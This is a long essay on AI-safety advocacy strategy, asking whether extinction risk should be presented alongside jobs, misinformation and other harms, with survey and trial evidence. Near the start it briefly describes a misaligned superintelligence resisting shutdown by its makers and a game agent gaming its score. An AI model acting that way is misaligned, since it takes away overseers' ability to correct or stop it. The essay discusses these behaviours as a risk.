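# Presenting AI extinction risk together with other AI risks, or separately

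## What is being decided, and how the dispute began

Extinction risk from AI is the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans, usually through loss of control over systems more capable than people. Those who want governments to act on it disagree about how to present it. Some would present it together with AI harms that more people already worry about, such as lost jobs and misinformation, while others would present it separately. The disagreement is mostly about how to campaign, and people who think extinction is equally likely can still take different sides.

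The argument for extinction risk starts with the stated goal of many leading AI companies, which is to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental work, including strategy and research. Developers train such systems rather than writing them line by line, and cannot reliably tell what goals the trained system will pursue. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) gives the harmless example of a program that is told to maximise its score in a racing game and may drive in circles, collecting coins that keep reappearing, instead of finishing the course. A system that planned and did science better than any human, but whose goal differed slightly from the one its makers intended, would have reason to keep them from switching it off, and they might be unable to overrule it.

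Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think AI will wipe out humankind if any company succeeds in building superintelligence. Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* describes their scenario, in which the AI uses up the earth's resources to power itself, killing all organic life. James Koppel, a software researcher whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humankind would be reason enough not to go ahead. Others reject the claim, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who holds that superintelligent machines would have no built-in desire to preserve themselves.

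The other AI risks are misinformation, job loss, bias, harm to children, environmental damage, surveillance and the concentration of power. Some of these already have victims. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, point to workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of AI systems, and to artists whose work companies have taken for profit. But the disappearance of most jobs is a forecast, just as extinction is, so not all of the other risks are present harms. A few dangers are hard to classify. A terrorist who used a chatbot to make a pathogen might kill a great many people without anyone losing control of an AI, and Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, treats that as a separate subject.

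### Three decisions behind one word

Packaging means presenting AI extinction risk together with other AI risks. A campaigner can do this in a message, a list of demands or a coalition, and can decide differently about each.

The first decision is about the message, meaning which risks appear in a speech, an advert or an open letter, and in what order. The lead message is the risk an audience hears about first and most prominently. When a campaigner leads with a familiar harm in the hope that people who respond to it will later come to care about extinction, that harm serves as an on-ramp. Whether it works depends partly on what one measures. A voter may tell a pollster that AI extinction is worrying and still rank it far below the price of food. That ranking is the issue's salience, which is distinct from worry. Mobilisation is a further step, from concern to actions such as signing a petition,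 writing to a representative, marching or voting. Any choice of message may also cause crowding out, in which attention to one risk reduces attention to another.

A campaign's reasons are separate from its demands, which are the specific actions it asks a government or company to take. The two need not match in number. A campaigner can talk about jobs, children and extinction and ask for one treaty, or talk only about extinction and ask for licences, audits and a new agency.

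Campaigners also have to choose their allies. A coalition consists of organisations or people who act together for a demand without sharing all their reasons. PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of human-level AI, works this way. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, told Transformer for the article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that it welcomes people with all sorts of concerns about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. A coalition always risks capture, in which the aims of other causes that joined the movement replace the movement's own.

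Coalitions aside, a campaign can give one reason or many and make one demand or many, which makes four combinations. The grid below is a sorting aid, and the campaigners do not use it. Its examples include *Keep the Coalition Large*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and OpenAI's proposals, which come from Roose (2023), *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. The other two are the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), both from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. According to Dawn, the declaration contains 34 principles and has the backing of the conservative Steve Bannon, progressives, labour unions and faith groups.

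| | One demand | Many demands |
|---|---|---|
| **One reason** | Yudkowsky and Soares: superintelligence would end humanity, so ban it. | OpenAI executives, as reported by Roose: very powerful AI needs careful management, so get the companies to cooperate, do more technical research and found an international safety agency. |
| **Many reasons** | Future of Life Institute, 2025: superintelligence threatens livelihoods, liberties, national security and perhaps survival, so prohibit it. | Future of Life Institute, 2026: companies are racing to replace people at work, in care and in decision-making, so adopt 34 principles. |

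A statement that gives many reasons for a single demand is hard to classify as presenting the risks together or separately. The 2025 statement lists several risks, including economic obsolescence and lost freedoms, with extinction last. But its signatories agree to only one prohibition, which would stay in force until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, and to nothing about deepfakes or copyright. Someone who wants to bring in the other harms and someone who wants to keep the other issues out could both sign it, and each could think they had won the argument.

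Yudkowsky and Soares are easy to misread for the same reason. Their plea not to package other issues with superintelligence is about what allies must agree on before they can work together, and on the same page they welcome anyone who wants the race stopped, whatever else that person is fighting for. Soares's objection to leading with job loss is about the message, so a campaigner could accept either objection and reject the other.

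### The pause letter of March 2023

The dispute took its present form in the spring of 2023, when two nonprofits published two appeals within ten weeks of each other.

In one paragraph of its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked whether people should let machines fill their information channels with propaganda, and whether they should automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humans, and risk losing control of civilisation. The letter does not use the word "extinction".

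The headline demand was for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, with a government moratorium if they could not arrange this quickly themselves. But the institute also wanted seven other things from developers and policymakers:

- regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
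- watermarks and other ways to tell real material from synthetic
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

The demand for watermarks addresses the question about propaganda, and the demand for institutions addresses the one about jobs. So the demands, like the questions, grouped several risks together, although only the pause was in the headline.

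The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Nine days after the letter's date, the Future of Life Institute reported in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) that more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed. The total on the letter's page has since reached 31,810. Roose noted that few signatories came from the leading AI laboratories.

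Struckman and Kupiec, who wrote their paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), emailed 143 early signatories to ask what they thought they were signing. They heard from 37 and spoke with 21. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not share the apocalyptic picture in parts of the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons were wrong, but signed because the big names on the list gave it a chance of public impact. Most of those interviewed brought up job displacement. Others talked about phishing, emotional attachment to chatbots, badly paid data labellers in poor countries, or the power of a few companies. The interviewees did share a wish for AI development to slow down.

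The sample is small and self-selected, and Struckman and Kupiec favored people with MIT connections because such people were more likely to reply, so it cannot be used to estimate the share of all signatories who feared extinction. Still, it shows that signing a text that gives many reasons is poor evidence of believing any one of them, and that some experts will sign a demand they think unrealistic if it draws attention to a concern of their own.

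Margaret Mitchell, whose research the institute had cited in support of the letter, told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, also complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. Yudkowsky thought a six-month moratorium would not fix the problem and wanted an indefinite, worldwide one.

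The criticism most relevant to whether AI risks should be presented together came from Gebru and colleagues, including Mitchell. They agreed with some of the institute's recommendations, such as watermarking, but rejected the reasons for them, especially the references to "powerful digital minds", which they considered hype that distracts from present harms. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, although its first two questions are about propaganda and jobs. Mentioning these concerns was evidently not enough to win over people who worked on them. Gebru and colleagues wanted transparency rules, accountability for the companies, and a say for the workers and migrants whom AI systems already affect. The institute replied in its FAQs that discrimination, misinformation and the other harms were "deeply concerning" too and that these were "not mutually exclusive challenges".

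### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, released the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with other large-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement mentions no other AI risk, and groups extinction with dangers from outside AI that governments already treat as matters of survival.

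The center deliberately kept the statement short. Dan Hendrycks, its director, told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who might disagree about the specific risks or the remedies, and that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He also told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, that with longer statements "people might object to small details". The center's short preamble said the statement was meant to make it easier to speak about the most severe risks and to create common knowledge that many experts took them seriously, meaning that these experts would also know that the others agreed. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry figures who had voiced such worries only in private.

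The statement gives one reason but makes no demands, because "should be a global priority" commits nobody to a pause, a licence or a treaty. It therefore falls outside the four-way grid.

More than 350 people working in AI signed, including the heads of the three companies that had mostly stayed away in March, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, also signed, as did Bill Gates, the congressman Ted Lieu and a former president of Estonia. Musk and Wozniak did not sign, and neither did any leader from Meta, which the center pointed out in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Bengio and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Andrew Barto were among those who signed both texts. The environmentalist Bill McKibben signed too, and Meyer asked him whether this might draw attention away from the climate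 cause. McKibben answered that, having watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, he was always hopeful that people might deal with one of these challenges in time.

Critics could no longer complain that the demand was wrong, so they objected that the statement lacked substance. A professor of AI, writing in Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”*, objected that the signatories, many of whom he knew and respected, had given no scenario for how extinction might happen, which left readers with general alarm and nothing to do. Of the eight categories of risk that the center described elsewhere on its website, he could see a route to extinction only in weapons. Meyer suspected that the lack of detail appealed to the company heads, since the statement made their technology sound powerful while "avoiding any concrete actions" that could limit them later. Critics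 also repeated the charge that warnings about extinction distract from present harms. The press release partly answered this charge. In it, the center called it crucial to address harms that people already suffer, and Hendrycks named malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks. An organisation can evidently issue a statement about extinction alone and still work on other risks.

Both organisers wanted signatures from people who disagreed with each other. The Future of Life Institute included more concerns so that each reader would have some reason to sign, but this also gave critics more to object to. The Center for AI Safety left out points of disagreement, which let a chief executive sign and carry on building AI. Its signatories, too, "don’t necessarily agree" on what the threat looks like or how to stop it, as Columbia Journalism Review put it.

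The absence of a call for a pause explains why the company heads signed the second text at least as well as its naming extinction alone. Altman's complaint about the first letter had been about the pause. Timing mattered too, because Hinton had held back from criticising any company while Google employed him, and he left between the two texts. The texts also differ in reasons, demands, length and organiser, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

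### The two cases in brief

The case for presenting the risks together starts with what people already care about. Extinction is hard to picture and frightening to think about, while screenwriters have already gone on strike over AI clauses and towns have protested against data centres. Climate campaigners faced a similar problem. As Transformer describes it, they made a global danger tangible by tying it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution, and united different groups behind one overall goal. AI companies and their investors have put more than $100 million into electing friendly politicians, and a few hundred worried experts would need a great many allies to match that. Misinformation, lost jobs and loss of control can also all come from a handful of companies racing to release systems they do not understand, so a campaigner who names them together is describing one problem.

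Opponents of presenting extinction risk together with other AI risks argue that it needs a different remedy. If superintelligence would kill everyone, only stopping it will prevent that, and a government could deal with deepfakes and unemployment without stopping it. People who disagree about AI art, military drones or chatbots in schools all have an interest in staying alive, so a campaign that requires agreement on each further issue loses allies without reducing the risk of extinction. Soares also objects on grounds of honesty. He argues that people who talk about job loss when they are really worried about extinction tend to sound slightly off, and that listeners notice. He also doubts that there is time to lead people gradually from familiar worries to extinction, and he does not expect a society to stop a race towards its own death if nobody has told it that the race is happening.

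## Choosing the risk to lead with when the audience is the public

The case for presenting the risks together depends on most people responding more readily to lost jobs or harm to children than to extinction. Researchers have tested this on two large samples, one American and one British, and extinction ranked last in both. In smaller studies, however, people who spent longer with the argument that AI could be catastrophic became more worried. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the large studies compared the risks with each other, while the small ones measured how one argument affected the people who heard it.

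### An American test of 18 messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and "existential risk", which covers extinction. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they tested the messages in an online survey of 1,063 Americans, and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

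The survey used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. When people rate messages one at a time, they tend to rate nearly everything highly, which makes it hard to tell which messages are more compelling. Picking a best and a worst forces them to choose, and it is much less work than ranking all 18.

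Suppose ten people see the same four messages, and each person picks the most and least compelling. A simple way to score a message is to subtract its "least compelling" picks from its "most compelling" picks, then divide by the number of times people saw it.

| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | (5 − 1) / 10 = +0.4 |
| Children | 3 | 1 | (3 − 1) / 10 = +0.2 |
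| Weapons | 1 | 3 | (1 − 3) / 10 = −0.2 |
| Extinction | 1 | 5 | (1 − 5) / 10 = −0.4 |

The scores add up to zero because people pick one message as best and one as worst in every question. A message they pick as best and worst equally often scores zero, and some message always has to come last.

In the real test, each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance is unlikely to explain a large gap between two of them. Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by those about children, with weapons of mass destruction in the middle. Respondents were more likely to pick the messages on inequality, mental health and extinction as the least persuasive, and extinction scored lowest. The three messages about children scored similarly, so that theme is a safer choice for a campaigner who is unsure of the wording.

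The ranking varied somewhat between groups. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children. Women favoured the messages about children more than men did, and people without children still ranked that theme second. Respondents aged 25 to 34 were the most receptive to the messages about inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health. The weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. A summary by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that took part in the work, therefore slightly overstates the result when it calls extinction the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

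Two of the four authors, Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala, work for the Seismic Foundation, which researches how to interest the public in AI risks. Jai Bhambra is at Blue State, a campaigning and communications agency, and Rowan Emslie is at the Centre for Future Generations. They recommend mobilising people over everyday harms and then pressing for rules that also reduce catastrophic risks, and the results favour that strategy. But they also believe that extinction risk is real, and mention that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail.

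Jobs came first in the survey, but participants in the accompanying focus groups rarely connected the threat to their jobs with politics, even though they cared a great deal about their jobs. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. People who take a message about job loss seriously may therefore respond by signing up for a course rather than by supporting the campaign.

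### A British trial of 11 arguments

*The Data Center Fight Is Going Global* (Rogers, Levin and Eubanks, 2026) briefly describes a randomised trial of which AI harms move people from concern to action. Social Change Lab, a British nonprofit that studies protest movements, tested 11 arguments on 3,467 people, covering harms that ranged from environmental damage and job losses to biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction caused by superintelligent AI. According to the article, the environmental effects of AI were the strongest predictor of willingness to act. Job loss ranked much lower, although people bring it up most often without prompting, and extinction came last.

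An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, gives some of the scores on the lab's index of willingness to act: 100 for environmental harm, 58 for job loss, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. According to the essay, the participants were British adults and the lab had registered the trial in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

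Rogers and colleagues do not explain how the lab calculated the index. The scores run from 14 to exactly 100, which suggests that the lab scaled the results to put the strongest argument at 100 but not to put the weakest at 0. However the lab calculated it, the extinction argument's score of 14 is a position on a scale, not the percentage of its readers who were willing to act.

In its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, the lab planned to give different groups different arguments and record both what people intended to do and what they did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaigning group. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signatures measure mobilisation better than anything in the American test, in which people only judged which message would move them. But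 the figure covers all the arguments together, so readers can't tell from it which ones produced the signatures. If the lab divided people evenly among the 11 arguments, about 315 read each one. With groups of that size and a signing rate near 25%, the rates for two arguments would have to differ by about seven percentage points to rule out chance with the usual 95% confidence.

The trial also found that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. The lab had expected something like this. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), it listed grievances first among the ingredients of a successful movement and described anger as the most obvious one. But the trial could randomly assign only the arguments, not the emotions, so people who were already inclined to protest may simply be angrier.

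Rogers and colleagues wrote their article partly to persuade climate organisers and funders to support campaigns against data centres. One of the lab's funders, the Climate Emergency Fund, has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups organising around data centres and AI, so it would welcome a result that ranks an environmental argument first. This doesn't show that the result is wrong, and the advance registration counts in its favour, but a campaigner would want to see another organisation replicate it.

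The same risk came last in both tests, but different risks came first, so a campaigner can't get the single best lead message from either ranking. Some of the difference comes from which themes each test included. The American test had no environmental theme, so we don't know whether data centres would have beaten jobs there. The British trial had an argument about relationships but none specifically about children and chatbots. The LessWrong essay describes this as an important gap because harm to a child tends to bring a quick political response. The countries also differ, and Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that inflation and living costs raised the score for jobs in the United States.

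### Why extinction might do badly

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the weak response to warnings about extinction. They acknowledge that they are inferring from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that any of the three applies to messages about AI.

One explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of their own death make people anxious, and they defend themselves by dismissing the reminders and holding more tightly to what they already believe. A title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might therefore catch people's attention and lose it almost immediately. Psychologists have found similar avoidance in other settings, including conversations about cancer care.

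But some of the paper's own evidence fits this explanation badly. The AI stories that interested the public most were about suicides, including those of two teenagers, and weapons of mass destruction scored better than inequality, which kills nobody directly. Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected public opinion and policy. They say it succeeded because viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. If familiarity was enough to make a film about mass death effective, then the unfamiliarity of AI extinction needs more attention than the fact that it involves dying.

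The second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. In the old chessboard story, a ruler agrees to give one grain for the first square and double the amount for each square after it, which comes to more than 18 quintillion grains over 64 squares. Experiments confirm that most people's guesses about this kind of growth are far too low, even when they are well educated and know about the bias. AI progress could compound in the same way if AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Someone who pictures steady progress will think a scenario like *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of rapid AI development, is unrealistic.

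People's tendency to underestimate rapid growth is well established, but it is doubtful that this bias explains which AI risks the public responds to. It makes it hard to believe that superintelligence could arrive soon, which matters when the message is a detailed forecast. But a short message saying that experts fear extinction doesn't require readers to estimate growth. The bias should also lead people to underestimate how quickly AI could take over their work, yet jobs came first in the American test.

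The third explanation is that extinction by AI is unlike anything people have experienced. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. A parent can easily imagine losing a child, but can compare a takeover by machines only to films like *The Terminator*, which make the idea look like fiction.

This explanation has the most support because it fits both the order of the themes in the American test and the search data that Trippenbach and colleagues collected. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low between 2021 and 2025, peaking in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had confided in a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues warn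 that search data are volatile and may not predict lasting mobilisation.

Still, the self-reference effect is a finding about memory, and people who remember a message may not sign a petition because of it. People also care about risks that they do not expect to suffer themselves. When Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes psychological research, asked people to rate their concern about AI from 0 to 5, their concern about its effects on society averaged 0.52 points higher than their concern about its effects on themselves. In the American test, people without children ranked children second. It seems to help if people can easily picture a harm happening to somebody. Campaigners can make a loss of control easier to picture by describing how it would begin and whom it would affect first, though the American test had too few messages on extinction to show whether this would raise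 the score.

### When people hear the argument at length

All three explanations predict that telling people about extinction will have little effect. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public lecture on AI extinction risk at Harvard University. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed identical anonymous surveys before and after the event.

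The main question was how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%, using the midpoint of each range. This rise in the median makes the change look larger than it was, because a few people crossing a boundary can move the median by a whole range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the respondents, 61% gave the same answer both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

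Most of the movement came from people who had heard less about the subject before:

| Heard or read about it before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

None of the 15 newcomers lowered their estimates after hearing about extinction, as some should have if the subject made them defensive. But they had all chosen to spend an evening at a talk with a frightening title, and people who avoid reminders of death would have stayed at home. The study is therefore some evidence that people who attend such a talk do not reject the argument, but it does not show how many people a campaigner could persuade to attend.

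The audience was unusual in other ways. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 YouGov poll that used the same wording and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The average also covers only the 89 people who completed both surveys. Another 40 answered only the first, and if some of them left because they were unimpressed, the average overstates the effect.

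The study had no control group either. Kestin and Soares could have given the same surveys to people who attended a different lecture, or who only read a summary of the book. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much came from answering the question again after an hour in which everyone present had treated it as serious. Kestin and Soares recognise that respondents may have felt some social pressure, which anonymity reduces but does not remove. Soares also gave the lecture being evaluated and co-wrote the study. These problems don't make a real effect implausible, but they do mean that the 20-point figure should not go into a campaign plan.

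An experiment at New York University and Boston University avoids some of these problems. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. To check that reading could change opinions in one session, the researchers gave 100 Americans a packet they called "Doomsday", with excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. One excerpt compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. The participants had signed up for a paid study on perceptions of AI and did not choose what they read, so they had not joined out of an interest in extinction.

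The 97 participants who passed a reading test came away with a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The answers about society were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they had not. For safety testing, the ratio was about 37. This second result is less secure than its ratio implies, because the questions about testing were different before and after, and every participant got them in the same order, so the questions themselves may have caused some of the change. The evidence was inconclusive on whether participants changed their minds about humans losing control of AI, the belief closest to extinction risk.

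Hou and colleagues compared readers of the Doomsday packet only with those readers' own earlier answers, not with the study's other groups, who read neutral explanations of AI. The packet also mixed catastrophic risks with other social harms, so it was an example of presenting the risks together. Better controlled survey experiments from the University of Zurich, which tested whether extinction risk distracts from other harms, also found that reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe.

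Reading or hearing about catastrophe at some length probably makes people more worried, so the length of a message matters to campaigners. A lecture, podcast or long article has time to explain why a machine without malice might kill everyone. An advert has only a few seconds, and a short message about extinction has to compete with one about harm to children, which needs no explanation.

### What a low ranking leaves open

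Maximum difference scaling shows which message people prefer, but not whether the least popular one works. In the worked example, extinction would have scored −0.4 whether all ten people would have signed a petition after reading any of the four messages or none of them would have. The test therefore doesn't support Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion that extinction fails to mobilise people. To find out, researchers would have to show one group a message about extinction and another group no message, then compare how many people in each group sign.

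Extinction's low score may also be partly due to how its messages were worded. Three messages are a small sample of the ways to talk about a risk, and one unpopular message can pull down the average for a whole theme. In one of the three mental health messages, the speaker found AI a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Respondents disliked that message so much that it lowered the theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero. Trippenbach and colleagues also compared plain statements of risk with appeals to consensus and with storytelling, and found that the theme mattered more than the approach. That makes it less likely that better wording would have put extinction first, but it could easily have moved extinction out of last place, since the next-lowest themes were not far ahead with several groups.

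A message also has to suit the action campaigners request. The British petition was for AI regulation, which is an obvious remedy for a polluting data centre or a biased algorithm. Someone fully convinced by the extinction argument might think regulation too weak and want a ban on superintelligence. Environmental campaigns can also give people something to do locally. A data centre needs planning and water permits, and local officials can refuse both. Residents of Seattle sent their city council more than 96,000 emails before it adopted a moratorium. No local body makes comparable decisions about extinction risk, so people who are equally willing to act on it may have less idea how. If that partly explains the extinction message's low score, campaigners could raise it by offering a specific and believable action, without changing the risk they lead with.

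The same caution applies to comparisons outside the laboratory. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures. Signing a petition takes much less time than marching through London, so it would be fairer to compare a petition about extinction with one about a data centre.

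Campaigners can also choose whether to appeal to anger. Messages about extinction usually describe a danger, and people tend to respond to danger with fear. But campaigners could also point out that companies are taking a risk with everyone's lives without asking them. In the Seismic Foundation's polling, 42% of people thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, against 33% who thought they did. An extinction message that blamed somebody might do better in a trial like Social Change Lab's. This is a guess based on a correlation, but it would be easy to test.

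Each message or argument in the American and British tests presented only one harm, so the rankings help in choosing which risk to mention first but don't show whether extinction should come second. A speech that opens with jobs and ends with extinction could benefit from its opening, or the ending might make the whole speech sound far-fetched. Someone who accepts both rankings can therefore still disagree with Trippenbach and colleagues about whether to mention extinction to the public at all.

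### Worry, importance and action

The Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey helps explain why so many people can worry about AI while so few do anything about it. It covered about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Of those surveyed, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, while 69% of parents worried about their children having a romantic relationship with an AI. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. But when the same people ranked the world's problems, they put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

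Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should link AI to problems the public already considers more important, such as unemployment. This approach has limits. Job loss is the harm people mention most, but in the British trial it was well behind environmental damage in getting them to act. The number of people who worry about a harm is therefore a poor guide to how many will do something about it. Polls in which a majority fears for its jobs are thus weaker evidence for leading with jobs. The Harvard study is equally weakened as evidence for leading with extinction, because Kestin and Soares asked the audience what it believed and did not ask it to do anything.

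The survey also suggests that the average member of the public may be the wrong target. The Seismic Foundation sorted its respondents into 20 groups by their attitudes and picked out five that were more concerned about AI or more exposed to it at work, and more likely to take civic action. One group, the Tech-Positive Urbanites, is mostly people in mid-level office jobs who use AI heavily and are twice as likely as the average respondent to think it could soon do almost everything in their work. The World Guardians are wealthier and slightly older. They vote, sign petitions and worry more about the world than about their own jobs, and 57% of them are concerned about AI making decisions in war. The foundation estimates that these two groups include about 51 million people in the five countries.

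A campaign needs a small share of the population to do a lot, so the preferences of these groups matter more than those of people who will never sign anything. Job loss seems the obvious message for the first group. The second group already thinks about dangers to the whole of society, so extinction may be less of a handicap there than it was in the general sample. This is a guess, because Trippenbach and colleagues tested their messages on a different set of people and broke the results down by age, sex, parenthood and vote.

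Reports conflict on whether concern about losing control of AI has changed. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the Seismic Foundation found that this concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while warnings about extinction increased. Such a fall would weaken the case for leading with extinction, since it suggests that the warnings failed or even backfired. But Trippenbach and Scala, who work for the foundation, and their two co-authors wrote in November 2025 that concern was holding steady at around 60%, citing the foundation's survey as one of their sources.

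The survey had a single round, in June 2025, so it cannot show a change over two years. A fall from 67% to 36% must come from comparing its result with an earlier poll, and two polls can differ by that much because they measure different things. One may count everybody who is at least somewhat concerned, and another only those who are very concerned. One may ask about machines escaping human control, and another about humans relying on them too much. Until somebody finds results for the same question, put to comparable samples at both dates, campaigners should not repeat the claim that concern has halved. The steady 60% is better supported, though it is a rough summary of several polls, and Trippenbach and colleagues mention others that point to a decline. If it is right, three years of prominent warnings did not make the public much more afraid or put people off.

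### After September 2026

All of these studies took place before September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. The American ranking was then 11 months old and the British one six months old. Perrigo (2026) wrote in the *Time* article *The AI Tipping Point* that the resignation had drawn public attention to AI safety, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter also described a surge of public attention.

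The attention probably helped messages about extinction, because answers to this kind of question follow the news. Trippenbach and colleagues thought that worries about global security had raised the score for weapons of mass destruction in their test. In the British trial, according to the LessWrong essay, anger about child safety rose sharply in people's written answers in the week when newspapers were full of stories about sexualised images produced by the chatbot Grok. A named person resigning from a leading company because of the danger also supplies some of what extinction messages lacked, since readers can picture a resignation more easily than a machine takeover.

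Such an effect may not last long. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023 and then fell back, and the international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November barely affected them. The suicide stories produced a larger response, but it also came in bursts that followed the news coverage.

A poll in late 2026 that finds more people worried about extinction would therefore answer only part of the question. Around 60% were already concerned about loss of control in 2025, and that did not make AI an important issue to them. It would be more useful to see whether AI has risen among the problems people consider most important, or to repeat the American test with the same 18 messages. Even if extinction ranked higher in the repeat, its absolute effect would still be unknown. To measure that effect, researchers would need a group that reads nothing and a petition that people can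 really sign. A fairly small organisation could afford this. Social Change Lab's proposal budgeted $13,175 to recruit participants for message experiments in the United States and Britain.

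## Choosing the risk to lead with when the audience is lawmakers

A message that does badly with the public may still work with lawmakers. Lawmakers are few enough to meet in person (the House of Commons has 650 members), and one who accepts a meeting has time for a longer argument than fits in an advert. But unlike someone signing a petition, lawmakers worry about whether their colleagues will think them odd, so a campaigner has to give them a reason to act that they can repeat to their own party.

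ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has tried to make extinction that reason in meetings with several hundred lawmakers.

### What ControlAI tells lawmakers and asks them to sign

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* describes a two-step campaign. The first step is to write policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, including a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, limits on AI that automates AI research, and licences for advanced systems. The second is to inform everyone involved in the democratic process, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and ask each of them to take a position on those policies.

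In Britain the staff send cold emails to lawmakers of all parties and brief those who reply, in person or online. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that García Martínez briefed just over 70 of them between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, usually with a colleague. Slightly more than a third were members of parliament (MPs), about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

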